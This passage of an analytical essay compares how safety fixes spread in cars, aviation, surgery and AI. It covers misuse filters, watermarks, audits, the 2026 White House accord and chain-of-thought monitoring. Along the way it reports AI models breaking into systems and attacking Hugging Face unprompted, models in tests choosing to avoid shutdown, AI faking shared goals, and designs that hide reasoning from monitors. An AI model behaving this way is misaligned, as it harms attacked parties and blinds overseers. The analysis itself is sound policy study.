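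The delay could also be useful to Anthropic. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the delay came soon after the company's record share offering, which raised $81 billion on November 19, so Anthropic was not short of money. In his essay, Amodei asked for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety improved as well, which would make his rivals wait too.

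### When rivals do not wait

Delaying training, like watermarking, hurts a company more if its rivals don't do it too. A company that delays alone may lose customers and staff, and perhaps its influence over how others build AI.

One might expect the fear of a catastrophe to hold everyone back, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. A simplified version of the argument has two companies, each of which expects the other to launch a powerful model if it does not do so itself. Launching costs $I$. With probability $q$ the launch causes a disaster that costs each company $D$, no matter which of them launched. If there is no disaster, the first company gains $V$ and the second gains $S$. The payoffs are

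$$\text{go first: } (1-q)V - qD - I \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } (1-q)S - qD$$

and the advantage of going first is

$$(1-q)(V-S) - I$$

The cost of the disaster cancels out when a company compares going first with waiting. Suppose $q$ is 10%, $V$ is 100, $S$ is 20 and $I$ is 5. If a disaster costs each company 5,000, going first is worth −415 and waiting is worth −482. Both companies would be much better off if neither launched, but each does 67 better by going first than by waiting. The advantage would still be 67 if the disaster cost only 50.

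Tan proposes two remedies. A government could make the company that launches first pay for the disaster on top of its own losses. To cancel the advantage of 67 in the example, this extra liability would have to exceed 670, which the company might be unable to pay. The companies could also agree to share the winnings, which would bring $S$ closer to $V$ and reduce the gain from launching first.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Tan assumes the winner takes nearly everything, but a chatbot that arrives six weeks late can still find customers. Tan's model therefore fits a final race to build an AI that dominates all others better than it fits Anthropic's delay. Tan also discusses an earlier model in which both sides hold back once the possible disaster outweighs the advantage of winning. In that model the players decide before the race begins, whereas in Tan's they are already racing.

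The simplified version also assumes both companies are equally careful. Suppose instead that a company puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it launches first and at 20% if its rival does. With $D$ at 5,000, going first reduces its expected loss by 500, and the larger $D$ is, the more reason it has to hurry. Anthropic justifies building advanced AI partly on the grounds that it will be more careful than others. It may be right, but every company in a race can easily believe this about itself.

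Pressure from rivals has already weakened one of Anthropic's promises. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it stopped promising to pause alone, arguing that this would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. Nine months later, in November, it delayed pretraining anyway. The delay was voluntary and reversible, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's attitude at the time than of what it would do if a rival were pulling ahead.

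Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead many times. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he thinks, circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

### Outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outside evaluators about the same access as its employees have. The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff would work inside the company and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their findings.

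The right to publish has limits, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the reasoning.

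Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible safety reason, since faster rivals would make the race more dangerous. But a company that cared only about profit would redact the same information, so the redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

Another difficulty is how evaluators are funded. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over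 five years. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, and Anthropic's contribution comes to a little over 1% of what it raised in its share offering. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies no matter who pays for the evaluations.

Government evaluators would not depend on the companies, but they could come under political pressure. The US body for this work, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had recently begun receiving informal reports from the centre's staff, which raised concerns about its independence.

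An audit can earn a company the trust of customers and lawmakers, and it may find faults that the company's own staff missed. But a company that lets outsiders publish bad news about its models may look worse than an unaudited rival whose models are less safe. If every company were audited, customers could compare the findings, and a good result could help sales, as crash-test ratings did for cars.

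### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the government's new term for AI). Each company promised four layers of control over its most advanced models: monitoring the models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The companies also promised to keep their models from breaking into other systems, which several models had done that summer. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements.

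The first version had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced some after its officials met with SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The last deadline is less firm, because the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

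In early December, the accord was therefore still mostly a set of promises. Anthropic had done more than signing required, since METR was already working inside the company and had published an assessment. But that can't be attributed to the accord, because Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in an essay earlier in September.

By agreeing to an internal team and an auditor, which cost little for companies of this size, the companies probably avoided stricter rules, at least for a while. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and that response left the industry to police itself. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only a start. The accord mentions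 possible future laws, and companies that have already hired auditors will find it harder to argue that a law requiring auditors would be too expensive.

A shared promise also reduces competitive pressure, but only if each company can see that the others are keeping it. It does not reduce the pressure from developers that did not sign.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and let the public verify them, for example through a report six months later. The accord's deadlines are more precise than the promises of 2023, but public verification has improved less. The external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and have no deadline for finishing their work.

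## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases range from brakes that drivers enjoyed to a training delay that no customer will notice. Commercial gain helps explain which fixes spread without a law requiring them. It explains less about how fast they spread, and almost nothing about how much they improved safety.

The table lists some parts of a case separately, because carmakers fitted seat belts decades before most drivers wore them.

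| Fix | Who pays | Who gains | Does the buyer notice? | Mandate | Adoption time | Measured safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front disc brakes | Car buyer | Driver, other road users | Yes, at every stop | None for discs, but tougher brake tests from 1976 | 6–7 years | 64 deaths prevented a year |
| Dual master cylinders | Car buyer | Occupants, other road users | Only if a brake line leaks | Yes, from 1968 | Under 2 years | 260 deaths prevented a year |
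| Front lap belts, fitted | Car buyer | Occupants who wear them | Yes, often as a nuisance | State laws from 1961 | 5–6 years | None unless worn |
| Seat belts, worn | Wearer, in effort | Wearer | Rarely notices the benefit | State laws from 1984 | About 34 years (11% to 90% of people in front) | 45% fewer deaths among wearers in cars |
| Changes made for crash tests | Carmaker, probably buyer | Belted occupants | Through published scores | No | 3.8 years | Some in cars, none detected in light trucks |
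| Jet engines | Airline | Airline, passengers | Yes | No | Unknown | Perhaps 0.56 to 0.21 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
| Better engine reliability under ETOPS | Makers, airlines | Airlines, passengers | Airlines do | Only for distant routes | Unknown | Shutdown rate more than halved, share due to ETOPS unknown |
| RLHF | Developer | Users | Yes, in the first answer | No | Unknown | Invented facts fell from 41% to 21% in one test |
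| Text watermarks | Developer | Teachers, editors, readers | Rarely, unless told | EU, from August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Misuse filters | Developer, wrongly refused users | Everyone | Mostly when wrongly refused | No | Unknown | Refused attacks rose from 14% to 95% in one test |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Developer | Everyone, if it works | No | No | One company only | Unknown |

Most of the unknowns are in the AI rows. The known AI safety gains were measured in tests, whereas the figures for brakes and seat belts are estimates of road deaths.

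### Adoption without a law

Disc brakes, jet engines and RLHF all spread without a law requiring them, and customers noticed the improvement almost immediately. Dual master cylinders were in fewer than 10% of new cars until a federal standard was approaching, and three-point belts were in about a quarter until a rule required them.

Some safety fixes that earn nothing have still been introduced without a law requiring them. Three leading AI developers installed misuse filters with no legal requirement and little customer demand, Google watermarked Gemini's text two years before it had to, and lap belts had reached a fifth of new cars before the first state required them. But none of these three fixes is known to have reached nearly everyone without a law.

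A commercial gain does not guarantee fast adoption, either. Power brakes, which add to the force of the driver's foot, sold mainly because they made braking easier, and Kahane found that they had a negligible effect on brake-defect crashes. They were on 26% of new domestic cars in 1960 and 87% in 1977, and their share then stopped growing. The formula used for disc brakes gives them an adoption time of about 25 years, four times as long as for discs. Some of the late growth probably came from discs, which usually needed power assistance on larger cars. Many car buyers evidently thought power brakes weren't worth the price, even though others paid for them for decades. This is more consistent with Griliches's finding that the size of the profit matters than with a simple division between profitable and unprofitable fixes.

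Factories face a similar choice when they reduce pollution. A plant can add a filter to its chimney, which catches pollution but usually earns nothing, or it can change its process to produce less pollution, which may also save energy and materials. Economists call the first "end-of-pipe" technology and the second "cleaner production". They correspond roughly to pure-cost and bundled fixes.

In spring 2003, research teams surveyed firms in Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Norway and the United States. *Environmental Innovation and Regulation*, a project summary from the German economic research institute ZEW, reports that cleaner production was more common than end-of-pipe equipment and was growing. Using the same survey, Frondel, Horbach and Rennings (2007) found in *End-of-Pipe or Cleaner Production Measures?* that cost savings tended to favour cleaner production, while regulation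 mattered more for end-of-pipe equipment.

We would expect this result if plants needed a law mainly for fixes that earned them nothing. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether regulation changed what the plants did. Strict rules may apply mostly to the dirtiest plants, where a filter is the only quick remedy. A manager who bought a new furnace to save fuel could also later count it as an environmental measure, which would make cleaner production look like a more common response to pollution than it was. The survey also compared kinds of equipment without measuring how fast each kind spread.

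### Laws and rewards

Carmakers switched to dual master cylinders, which a federal standard required, much faster than to disc brakes. A mandate can work faster than the market because it sets one date for every new car instead of depending on each buyer's choice.

Laws had much less control over what people did after they bought the car. Belt use rose quickly after the first belt laws but took decades more to reach 90%. Congress soon barred NHTSA from requiring the ignition interlock.

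Rules can also create a commercial gain. ETOPS let airlines earn money from reliable engines, and crash-test ratings gave carmakers better scores for protecting belted occupants. The reward has to go to the company that would pay for the fix. Airlines with larger planes, which gained no routes from fire suppression, resisted the system that Boeing had offered on its twin-engine planes.

Frondel and colleagues similarly suggest charging factories for waste and energy so that cleaner production saves them more. Suppose a cleaner process costs $60,000 a year more than a filter but saves $50,000 in energy, so the filter is $10,000 cheaper. If the plant must also pay $20,000 for waste that the cleaner process would avoid, the cleaner process is $10,000 cheaper.

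They also found that plants with general management systems or specific environmental management tools tended towards cleaner production. Such tools may help managers notice waste they had been paying for, much as United Airlines found unexpected savings through ETOPS maintenance. But well-run plants may simply be more likely to have both the tools and the cleaner processes.

### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

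People were slowest to adopt seat belts when they had to fasten them on every trip. One case can't show that the repeated effort was the reason, but nineteenth-century surgery is a useful comparison. *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) contrasts anaesthesia, which spared patients the pain of an operation, with antisepsis, which killed germs on wounds, hands and instruments.

A dentist demonstrated ether as an anaesthetic to surgeons in Boston in October 1846. Surgeons in Paris and London were using it by mid-December, and within seven years nearly every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia. In the same period, infection killed as many as half the patients who had major operations. In 1867 the surgeon Joseph Lister published a method of preventing infection with carbolic acid, but the method took a generation to become routine.

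Gawande points to two differences to explain why anaesthesia spread faster than antisepsis. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and did their harm well after the operation. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's work calmer, whereas carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. He rejects an economic explanation, because a lower death rate should have attracted paying patients just as painless surgery did, and patients who survived were more likely to pay their bills. Antisepsis was also no harder to carry out, since anaesthesia required surgeons to obtain ether, build an inhaler and keep adjusting it.

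But surgeons might well have paid for a calmer operation, which makes anaesthesia look like a bundled fix. Patients could also tell at once whether an operation hurt, but could hardly compare surgeons' death rates. The commercial reward for anaesthesia may therefore have been larger than Gawande allows.

Hospital records also make the contrast less sharp. In *Operations Without Pain* (2006), the historian Stephanie Snow found that surgeons at the London Hospital used chloroform, which had largely replaced ether in Britain, in 60% of amputations in 1852. After a series of deaths under chloroform in the city frightened them, they used it in 14% in 1853 and 9% in 1854. Gawande writes that nearly every hospital had adopted anaesthesia by 1853, but six out of seven amputation patients at this one went without it that year.

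Other hospitals cut back less. At King's College Hospital, the number of operations under anaesthesia fell by 18% in 1854. The casebooks of one London anaesthetist suggest that surgeons caused the decline because they had become wary of anaesthesia, while paying patients still wanted it. He treated 17% fewer hospital patients that year but only 6% fewer private ones, and he gave private patients more anaesthetics for dental work than before.

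American surgeons were also selective with anaesthesia at first. They favoured patients they believed were more sensitive to pain, such as women and the rich, according to Coulehan (1998) in *A Calculus of Suffering*, a summary of Martin Pernick's history of the same name. By the Civil War of 1861–65, anaesthesia was nearly universal in the Union army, whose surgeons performed at least 80,000 operations with it and 254 without, according to HistoryNet.

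Fear of lawsuits also influenced which anesthetic surgeons used. Chloroform was easier to give than ether but more likely to kill. Surgeons in Boston went back to ether because they feared being sued if a patient died, while London surgeons kept chloroform for its convenience. The Americans gave up little by choosing the safer drug, though, because they had found an effective way to give ether.

Antisepsis was much harder to judge. Worboys (2013) argues in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery* that critics had good reasons for doubt, given what surgeons knew at the time. Lister kept changing his method, and critics took this as a sign that earlier versions had failed. One Leeds surgeon reported that his colleagues had tried the method and given it up, while another Leeds surgeon blamed any failures on surgeons who had not followed Lister's rules closely enough.

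Hospitals often performed too few operations to settle such disputes. The London Hospital performed 22 amputations in 1854. If half of those patients normally died and a new method halved the risk, a surgeon would expect about 11 deaths in one year and five or six in the next. A run of milder injuries could produce a similar fall. Lister mostly published detailed case histories instead of statistics because he thought they would be more persuasive when patients were few and their conditions varied.

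Surgeons often adopted only part of Lister's method. Gawande describes trainees' experience in Boston two decades after Lister's first reports, when surgeons soaked their instruments in carbolic acid but washed their hands carelessly and operated in coats stiff with old blood. Cross writes in *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol* that few in England followed the method thoroughly in 1875, although there was enthusiasm for it in Germany. *The little-known history of cleanliness and the forgotten pioneers of handwashing* says instead that Lister's approach spread swiftly, helped by the hundreds of students he taught. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as adoption, since trying carbolic acid was much easier than following every step.

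Anaesthesia, like antisepsis, took effort at every operation, but surgeons saw the result each time. Repeated effort therefore seems to slow adoption mainly when people can't see what it achieves. It seemed to matter little whether people were protecting themselves, as with seat belts, or someone else, as with antisepsis.

The same problem can hold back a fix that costs nothing. According to Gawande, holding a small or premature newborn against the mother's skin cuts deaths by a third. At a hospital he visited in north India, a trained nurse had offered this to a mother, who refused because she was cold, and the nurse saw no reason to persuade her. A baby who is slightly too cold looks well and usually goes home before falling ill. Staff at the hospitals he visited in the region followed only about ten of 29 recommended practices in an average birth.

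### Speed and lives saved

How fast a safety fix spreads is a poor guide to how many lives it saves. Among the car fixes, dual master cylinders spread fastest and prevented about four times as many deaths as disc brakes. Seat belt use spread far more slowly than either, but it saved more than 12,000 lives in 2012 alone.

Cost does not change the ranking of the two brake improvements. Kahane counted 16.9 injuries that put someone in hospital as equal to one death. On that scale, dual cylinders prevented the equivalent of

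$$260 + \frac{2{,}500}{16.9} \approx 408 \text{ deaths a year}$$

at a cost of $170 million, or 2.4 per million dollars. Discs prevented 0.5 per million.

The number of lives anaesthesia saved is even less clear. *The Greatest of the Victorians*, an early account of Lister's work, states that hospitals had more infection in the 1860s than in the 1840s because of what chloroform enabled surgeons to do. Snow's figures make this plausible. One surgeon at King's College Hospital operated on one in eight of his patients before ether and one in three afterwards. If the risk of infection per operation stayed the same, his patients would have had more than twice as many infections. But some of the extra operations probably saved lives, because patients who no longer feared the pain agreed to minor surgery before a limb had to be amputated.

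### How the choice of cases affects the patterns

There are only seven cases, and they are not independent. The same few carmakers made the decisions about brakes and seat belts, and a few AI companies appear in all four AI cases. If Anthropic had different leaders, several rows of the table might change together.

The cases are also famous, and fixes that nobody adopts rarely become famous. Kahane chose disc brakes and dual master cylinders because they were two of the most notable and universal changes in car brakes and their effects were easier to measure. Carmakers had also improved brake linings and rebalanced the front and rear brakes, but he thought most of these changes were too small or too gradual to evaluate from crash records. His study would have left out a brake improvement that slowly reached a third of cars and then disappeared.

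Studying only the safety fixes that spread can hide an important difference in how often each kind spreads. Suppose engineers propose 100 fixes that also improve the product and 100 that only add cost, and 50 of the first kind spread but only ten of the second. If historians study only the 60 that spread, both kinds will seem to succeed every time. The ten that only add cost might even seem to have spread faster, if most of them spread because of a law.

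Mandates also tend to cover fixes that are already cheap and ready. The 1966 act that gave the US government power over car safety required standards to be practicable, which made it harder to impose an expensive or unready fix. Dual master cylinders were cheap, and some makers had been fitting them since 1962. Similarly, text watermarks cost very little to run before the European requirement took effect, and existing engines could meet the first ETOPS limit. Some of the speed that seems to come from a law may therefore come from earlier work that made the fix cheap and reliable. Dual cylinders are still good evidence that a mandate can quickly spread a ready fix that few buyers ask for, but much weaker evidence that it would work as quickly for a fix that is still expensive or unproven.

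## What quick adoption so far says about AI fixes that earn nothing

The main AI developers adopted RLHF quickly, but a company that cared only about sales would have done the same. The speed is therefore weak evidence that developers will adopt safety methods that earn them nothing. Misuse filters are better evidence, because customers have little reason to want them. Simple arithmetic shows how much better this evidence is, and how much that depends on what we assume about the developers' motives.

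### The inference in numbers

Suppose every developer is one of two types. A *willing* developer adopts safety fixes even when they earn nothing, and a *profit-only* developer adopts only profitable ones. Before looking at the evidence, we think a given developer is equally likely to be either type. We invented this setup and all the probabilities below to illustrate the reasoning.

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

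$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{willing})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{profit-only})}$$

Suppose a willing developer would adopt RLHF with probability 0.95 and a profit-only developer with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$, so starting from even odds, seeing a developer adopt RLHF raises the probability that it is willing from 50% to 51%.

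If the same developer also adopts a costly misuse filter, which a willing developer would do with probability 0.6 and a profit-only developer with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds that the developer is willing rise to 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%. It would take about 33 independent fixes like RLHF to move the odds as far as this one filter. The speed at which the developer adopted RLHF is little evidence of willingness, since a profit-only developer had just as much reason to adopt it quickly.

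### Other motives and other developers

The 86% depends heavily on the assumption that a profit-only developer would install the filter only one time in ten. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or a ruinous scandal could make such a developer much more likely to install it.

| Chance that a profit-only developer installs the filter | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the developer is willing |
|---|---|---|
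| 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 51% |

In the last row, the filter adds nothing to what we already knew from RLHF. Nobody can measure these chances, so people who agree on every fact about Anthropic's filters can still reasonably disagree about what to conclude from them.

The calculation also concerns one developer at a time. If a developer adopted RLHF but not the filter, the likelihood ratio for the missing filter is $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$, and the probability that this developer is willing falls to 32%. Suppose three of six developers use the filter and three do not. If their types are independent, the chance that all six are willing is

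$$0.86^3 \times 0.32^3 \approx 2\%$$

For a danger that any one unfiltered model could cause, this 2% matters more than the 86%.

We also hear more about companies that adopt safety measures than about those that don't. Suppose instead that all six developers are the same type and decide independently, and we learn only that at least one uses the filter. The probability of this is $1-0.4^6 \approx 0.996$ if they are willing and $1-0.9^6 \approx 0.47$ if they are profit-only. The likelihood ratio is then 2.1 instead of 6, and the probability that they are willing is 69%.

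Developers' willingness to adopt a safety fix that earns nothing depends on how much they must give up, so they don't divide neatly into those that will and those that won't. Anthropic paid for its first practical filters but later withdrew its promise to pause training even if rivals carried on. A company can sincerely accept a small sacrifice and refuse a larger one, so the adoption of a filter is evidence mainly about fixes that require a similar sacrifice.

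### What quick adoption does show

The fast adoption of RLHF and misuse filters shows that developers can add a safety method to a product quickly when they want to. So when a developer leaves out a ready and inexpensive fix for years, as OpenAI did with its text watermark, technical difficulty is probably not the reason.

There are also few companies to persuade. Farmers had to be persuaded one at a time to plant hybrid corn, but the six companies that signed the White House accord include most of the leading American developers. A law or a handful of large customers could change what most users of advanced AI get within a year or two. But if even one company refused, many users would go without the change, and the accord does not cover Chinese developers.

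These are reasons to expect a mandate or a commercial reward to quickly spread a fix that is ready, as the federal brake standard did with dual master cylinders, but they give no reason to expect the fix to spread without either.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that it hardly matters whether developers care about safety if competition forces them all to adopt the methods that make AI safe. The argument starts from the premise that the financial incentives to build more powerful AI are too strong for companies to resist. Developers have no reason to refuse a method with no alignment tax, and they have a reason to adopt one with a negative tax, because a developer that refuses it falls behind.

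AE Studio's main example is RLHF. The company argues that the leading developers all use it, probably because they could not compete without it rather than out of deep concern about AI catastrophes. In the best case AE Studio can imagine, researchers would find a method that removed the risk of catastrophe and improved AI so clearly that everyone had to use it.

AE Studio thinks researchers may have neglected such methods out of a misplaced worry about speeding up AI. It surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing AI's abilities are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance those abilities. The respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to such work.

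The company's chief executive extends this argument in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). He compares alignment to precision guidance for weapons, which began as million-dollar prototypes and became an affordable component after years of military investment. He also cites the F-16 fighter. Military leaders first dismissed its light design as naive, but air forces around the world bought it because it fought better than heavier planes. Alignment may likewise look like a burden until customers find they prefer AI they can rely on.

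Rosenblatt lists ten recent studies in which an alignment method also improved performance. In one, a small model that corrects a larger model's answers made them more helpful, harmless and honest. In another, averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF preserved more of its original abilities. But as Rosenblatt summarises them, five of the ten mainly improved accuracy in mathematics, factual questions or planning. A developer would want those gains regardless of alignment, and a model that plans better is not necessarily safer.

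The claim about falling costs has better support. Anthropic's engineers cut the computing cost of misuse filters to about 1% of the cost of running a model, although customers were not asking for filters. That 1% is still an added expense. Precision guidance also became cheap because armies kept buying it, and somebody has to pay for the expensive early versions of a safety method too.

In its argument, AE Studio assumes that developers care only, or almost only, about profit, so it gives no reason to expect them to adopt methods that earn nothing. It predicts that fewer methods will turn out to earn nothing. Rosenblatt concedes that not every alignment technique will have a negative tax. He proposes that, in the early stages, governments offer grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to companies that use the best alignment methods. Such rewards could make a fix that earns nothing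 by itself worth adopting, as ETOPS did for some of the safety equipment on twin-engine planes.

### What a whole safe system costs

Readers of AE Studio's post objected that it compared the wrong things. A model with RLHF is more useful than the same model without it, but a developer can also choose RLHF without the safety part. One reader doubted that a model would get any worse if the people rating its answers rewarded only helpfulness, not harmlessness. Users who dislike refusals might even prefer it. Compared with that alternative, the safety part of RLHF has a positive alignment tax.

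Another reader pointed out that alignment work can improve AI on average while a safe system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. Suppose a model scores 70 on a set of tests and needs ten methods to be safe. Nine of them each raise the score by 2 points, and the tenth lowers it by 15. With all ten, the model scores 73, so the methods have a negative tax as a group. But a developer that leaves out the tenth gets a model that scores 88, 15 points more than the safe one. Competition therefore favours leaving out the method that earns nothing.

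A third objection is that alignment has a cost even when it raises a model's score, if the developer could have improved the model more by spending the same money on something else.

AE Studio accepted that improving AI through alignment research does not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It replied that RLHF changes a model's behaviour far more than refusals do, and that in some methods the gain in ability is essential to how the method works. This is a fair defence of looking for such methods, but it leaves open whether they will be enough to make a system safe. The example of the ten methods shows why the answer to that question matters more than the average.

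### Cheap methods with the same weaknesses

The methods with a low safety tax may also fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment methods and asked under which conditions each might fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept the method's safety tax. The other six include sudden jumps in ability, AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and tasks that are about as hard to check as to do. The last column shows how many of those six apply to each method, according to Dung and Mai's table.

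| Method | How it works | Would developers accept the cost? | Other failure conditions, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the model's answers | Yes | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written rules | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | 6 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty | Yes | 2 |
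| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits each task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger AI | No | 1 |
| Scientist AI | The AI explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals | No | 0, with 2 unclear |

Developers often plan to combine several imperfect methods, so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai calculate the risk for ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If the methods always fail together, the risk stays at 10%, the same as with one method. In an intermediate case, if there is a 5% chance of a condition that defeats every method at once, adding more methods with the same weakness cannot bring the risk below 5%.

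RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all fit easily into the way developers already train models. According to Dung and Mai, this explains both why they cost little and why they share so many weaknesses. A company that adopts only profitable safety methods could therefore use many of them and be little better protected than if it used one.

Representation engineering is a hopeful exception, since it seems to have a low alignment tax and few of these weaknesses. Dung and Mai rate this tax as acceptable in their table but call it moderate in their discussion, which is not entirely consistent. They also suggest that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and to collusion between AIs, but they don't count either against it in the table. They describe their analysis as exploratory, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

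Dung and Mai think private developers are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because they would risk falling behind. Publicly funded projects might pay, since they do not face the same competition. Dung and Mai base this prediction on incentives and have no data on what developers have adopted. Anthropic's filters and its delay in pretraining show that a private company will sometimes make a sacrifice for safety, but giving up AI that pursues goals would be a far larger one. Companies sell such AI as agents that carry out long tasks, and a developer that stopped would lose much of its business.

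### Designing a method to be cheap

Researchers can also try to make safety methods so cheap and easy to use that developers have little reason to refuse them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue that developers are more likely to use a method if it is simple to implement and does little damage to a model's abilities. They tested one that only adds documents to the model's training text and requires no new training algorithm.

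A model may pick up expectations about how AI behaves from what people write about AI, much of which describes AI going wrong. Tice and colleagues used other models to write millions of articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with these documents as about 1% of their training text and some without. Then they gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two options, one harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown.

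The model chose the harmful option 45% of the time without the extra documents and 9% of the time with them. The documents covered situations like those in the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 45% to 31%. After ordinary safety training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the extra documents still chose the harmful option less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model without them.

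Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only during the last 10% of the model's basic training on text, before safety training. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model, which would cost far less than training a new one.

Average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the researchers added the documents. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax and expect small adjustments to reduce it. A company that advertises its test scores might disagree, especially since one version fell from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. But the researchers could not afford to train each version several times, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well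 through a long task.

Even if this fix didn't reduce the model's performance, it would still earn the developer nothing, because few customers would notice how a model handles a choice about its own shutdown.

### When a bundle comes apart

A fix that improves both safety and the product can also become one that earns nothing, if developers find a way to get the commercial gain without the safety. This may be happening to the written reasoning of AI models. Developers taught models to write out a chain of thought because it improves their answers, but it also lets people read what a model is doing and why. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity for safety, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

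Readable reasoning has already proved useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The policy expert Peter Wildeford said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

In a disc brake, the same part gives the driver better control and prevents some crashes, so a carmaker cannot easily sell one benefit without the other. With written reasoning, the better answers come from the extra steps of thought, but the safety benefit comes from the model putting those steps into words. If a model can take the steps without words, the developer can still sell the better answers and loses only the safety benefit, which customers don't pay for.

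Kahn reports that OpenAI used a design of this kind, called *recurrent depth*, in part of its model Astra. The model repeatedly passes its internal calculations through the same layers, so it can do some of its thinking without writing it down. The design can save considerable computing at a time when many businesses complain about the price of advanced AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning readable. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI also disputed the original report about the technique. It acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this was not intentional.

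We therefore don't know that OpenAI gave up readability to save money. Several of the experts Kahn describes worried less about Astra than about rivals who might copy the technique and take it further. To see why rivals might be tempted, suppose an unreadable design would save 20% of the computing for a service that spends $1 billion a year on running its models. Keeping the reasoning readable would then cost the service $200 million a year, about 20 times as much as Anthropic's cheapest filter would. The 20% is invented, but a saving of even a few percent would exceed the cost of the filter.

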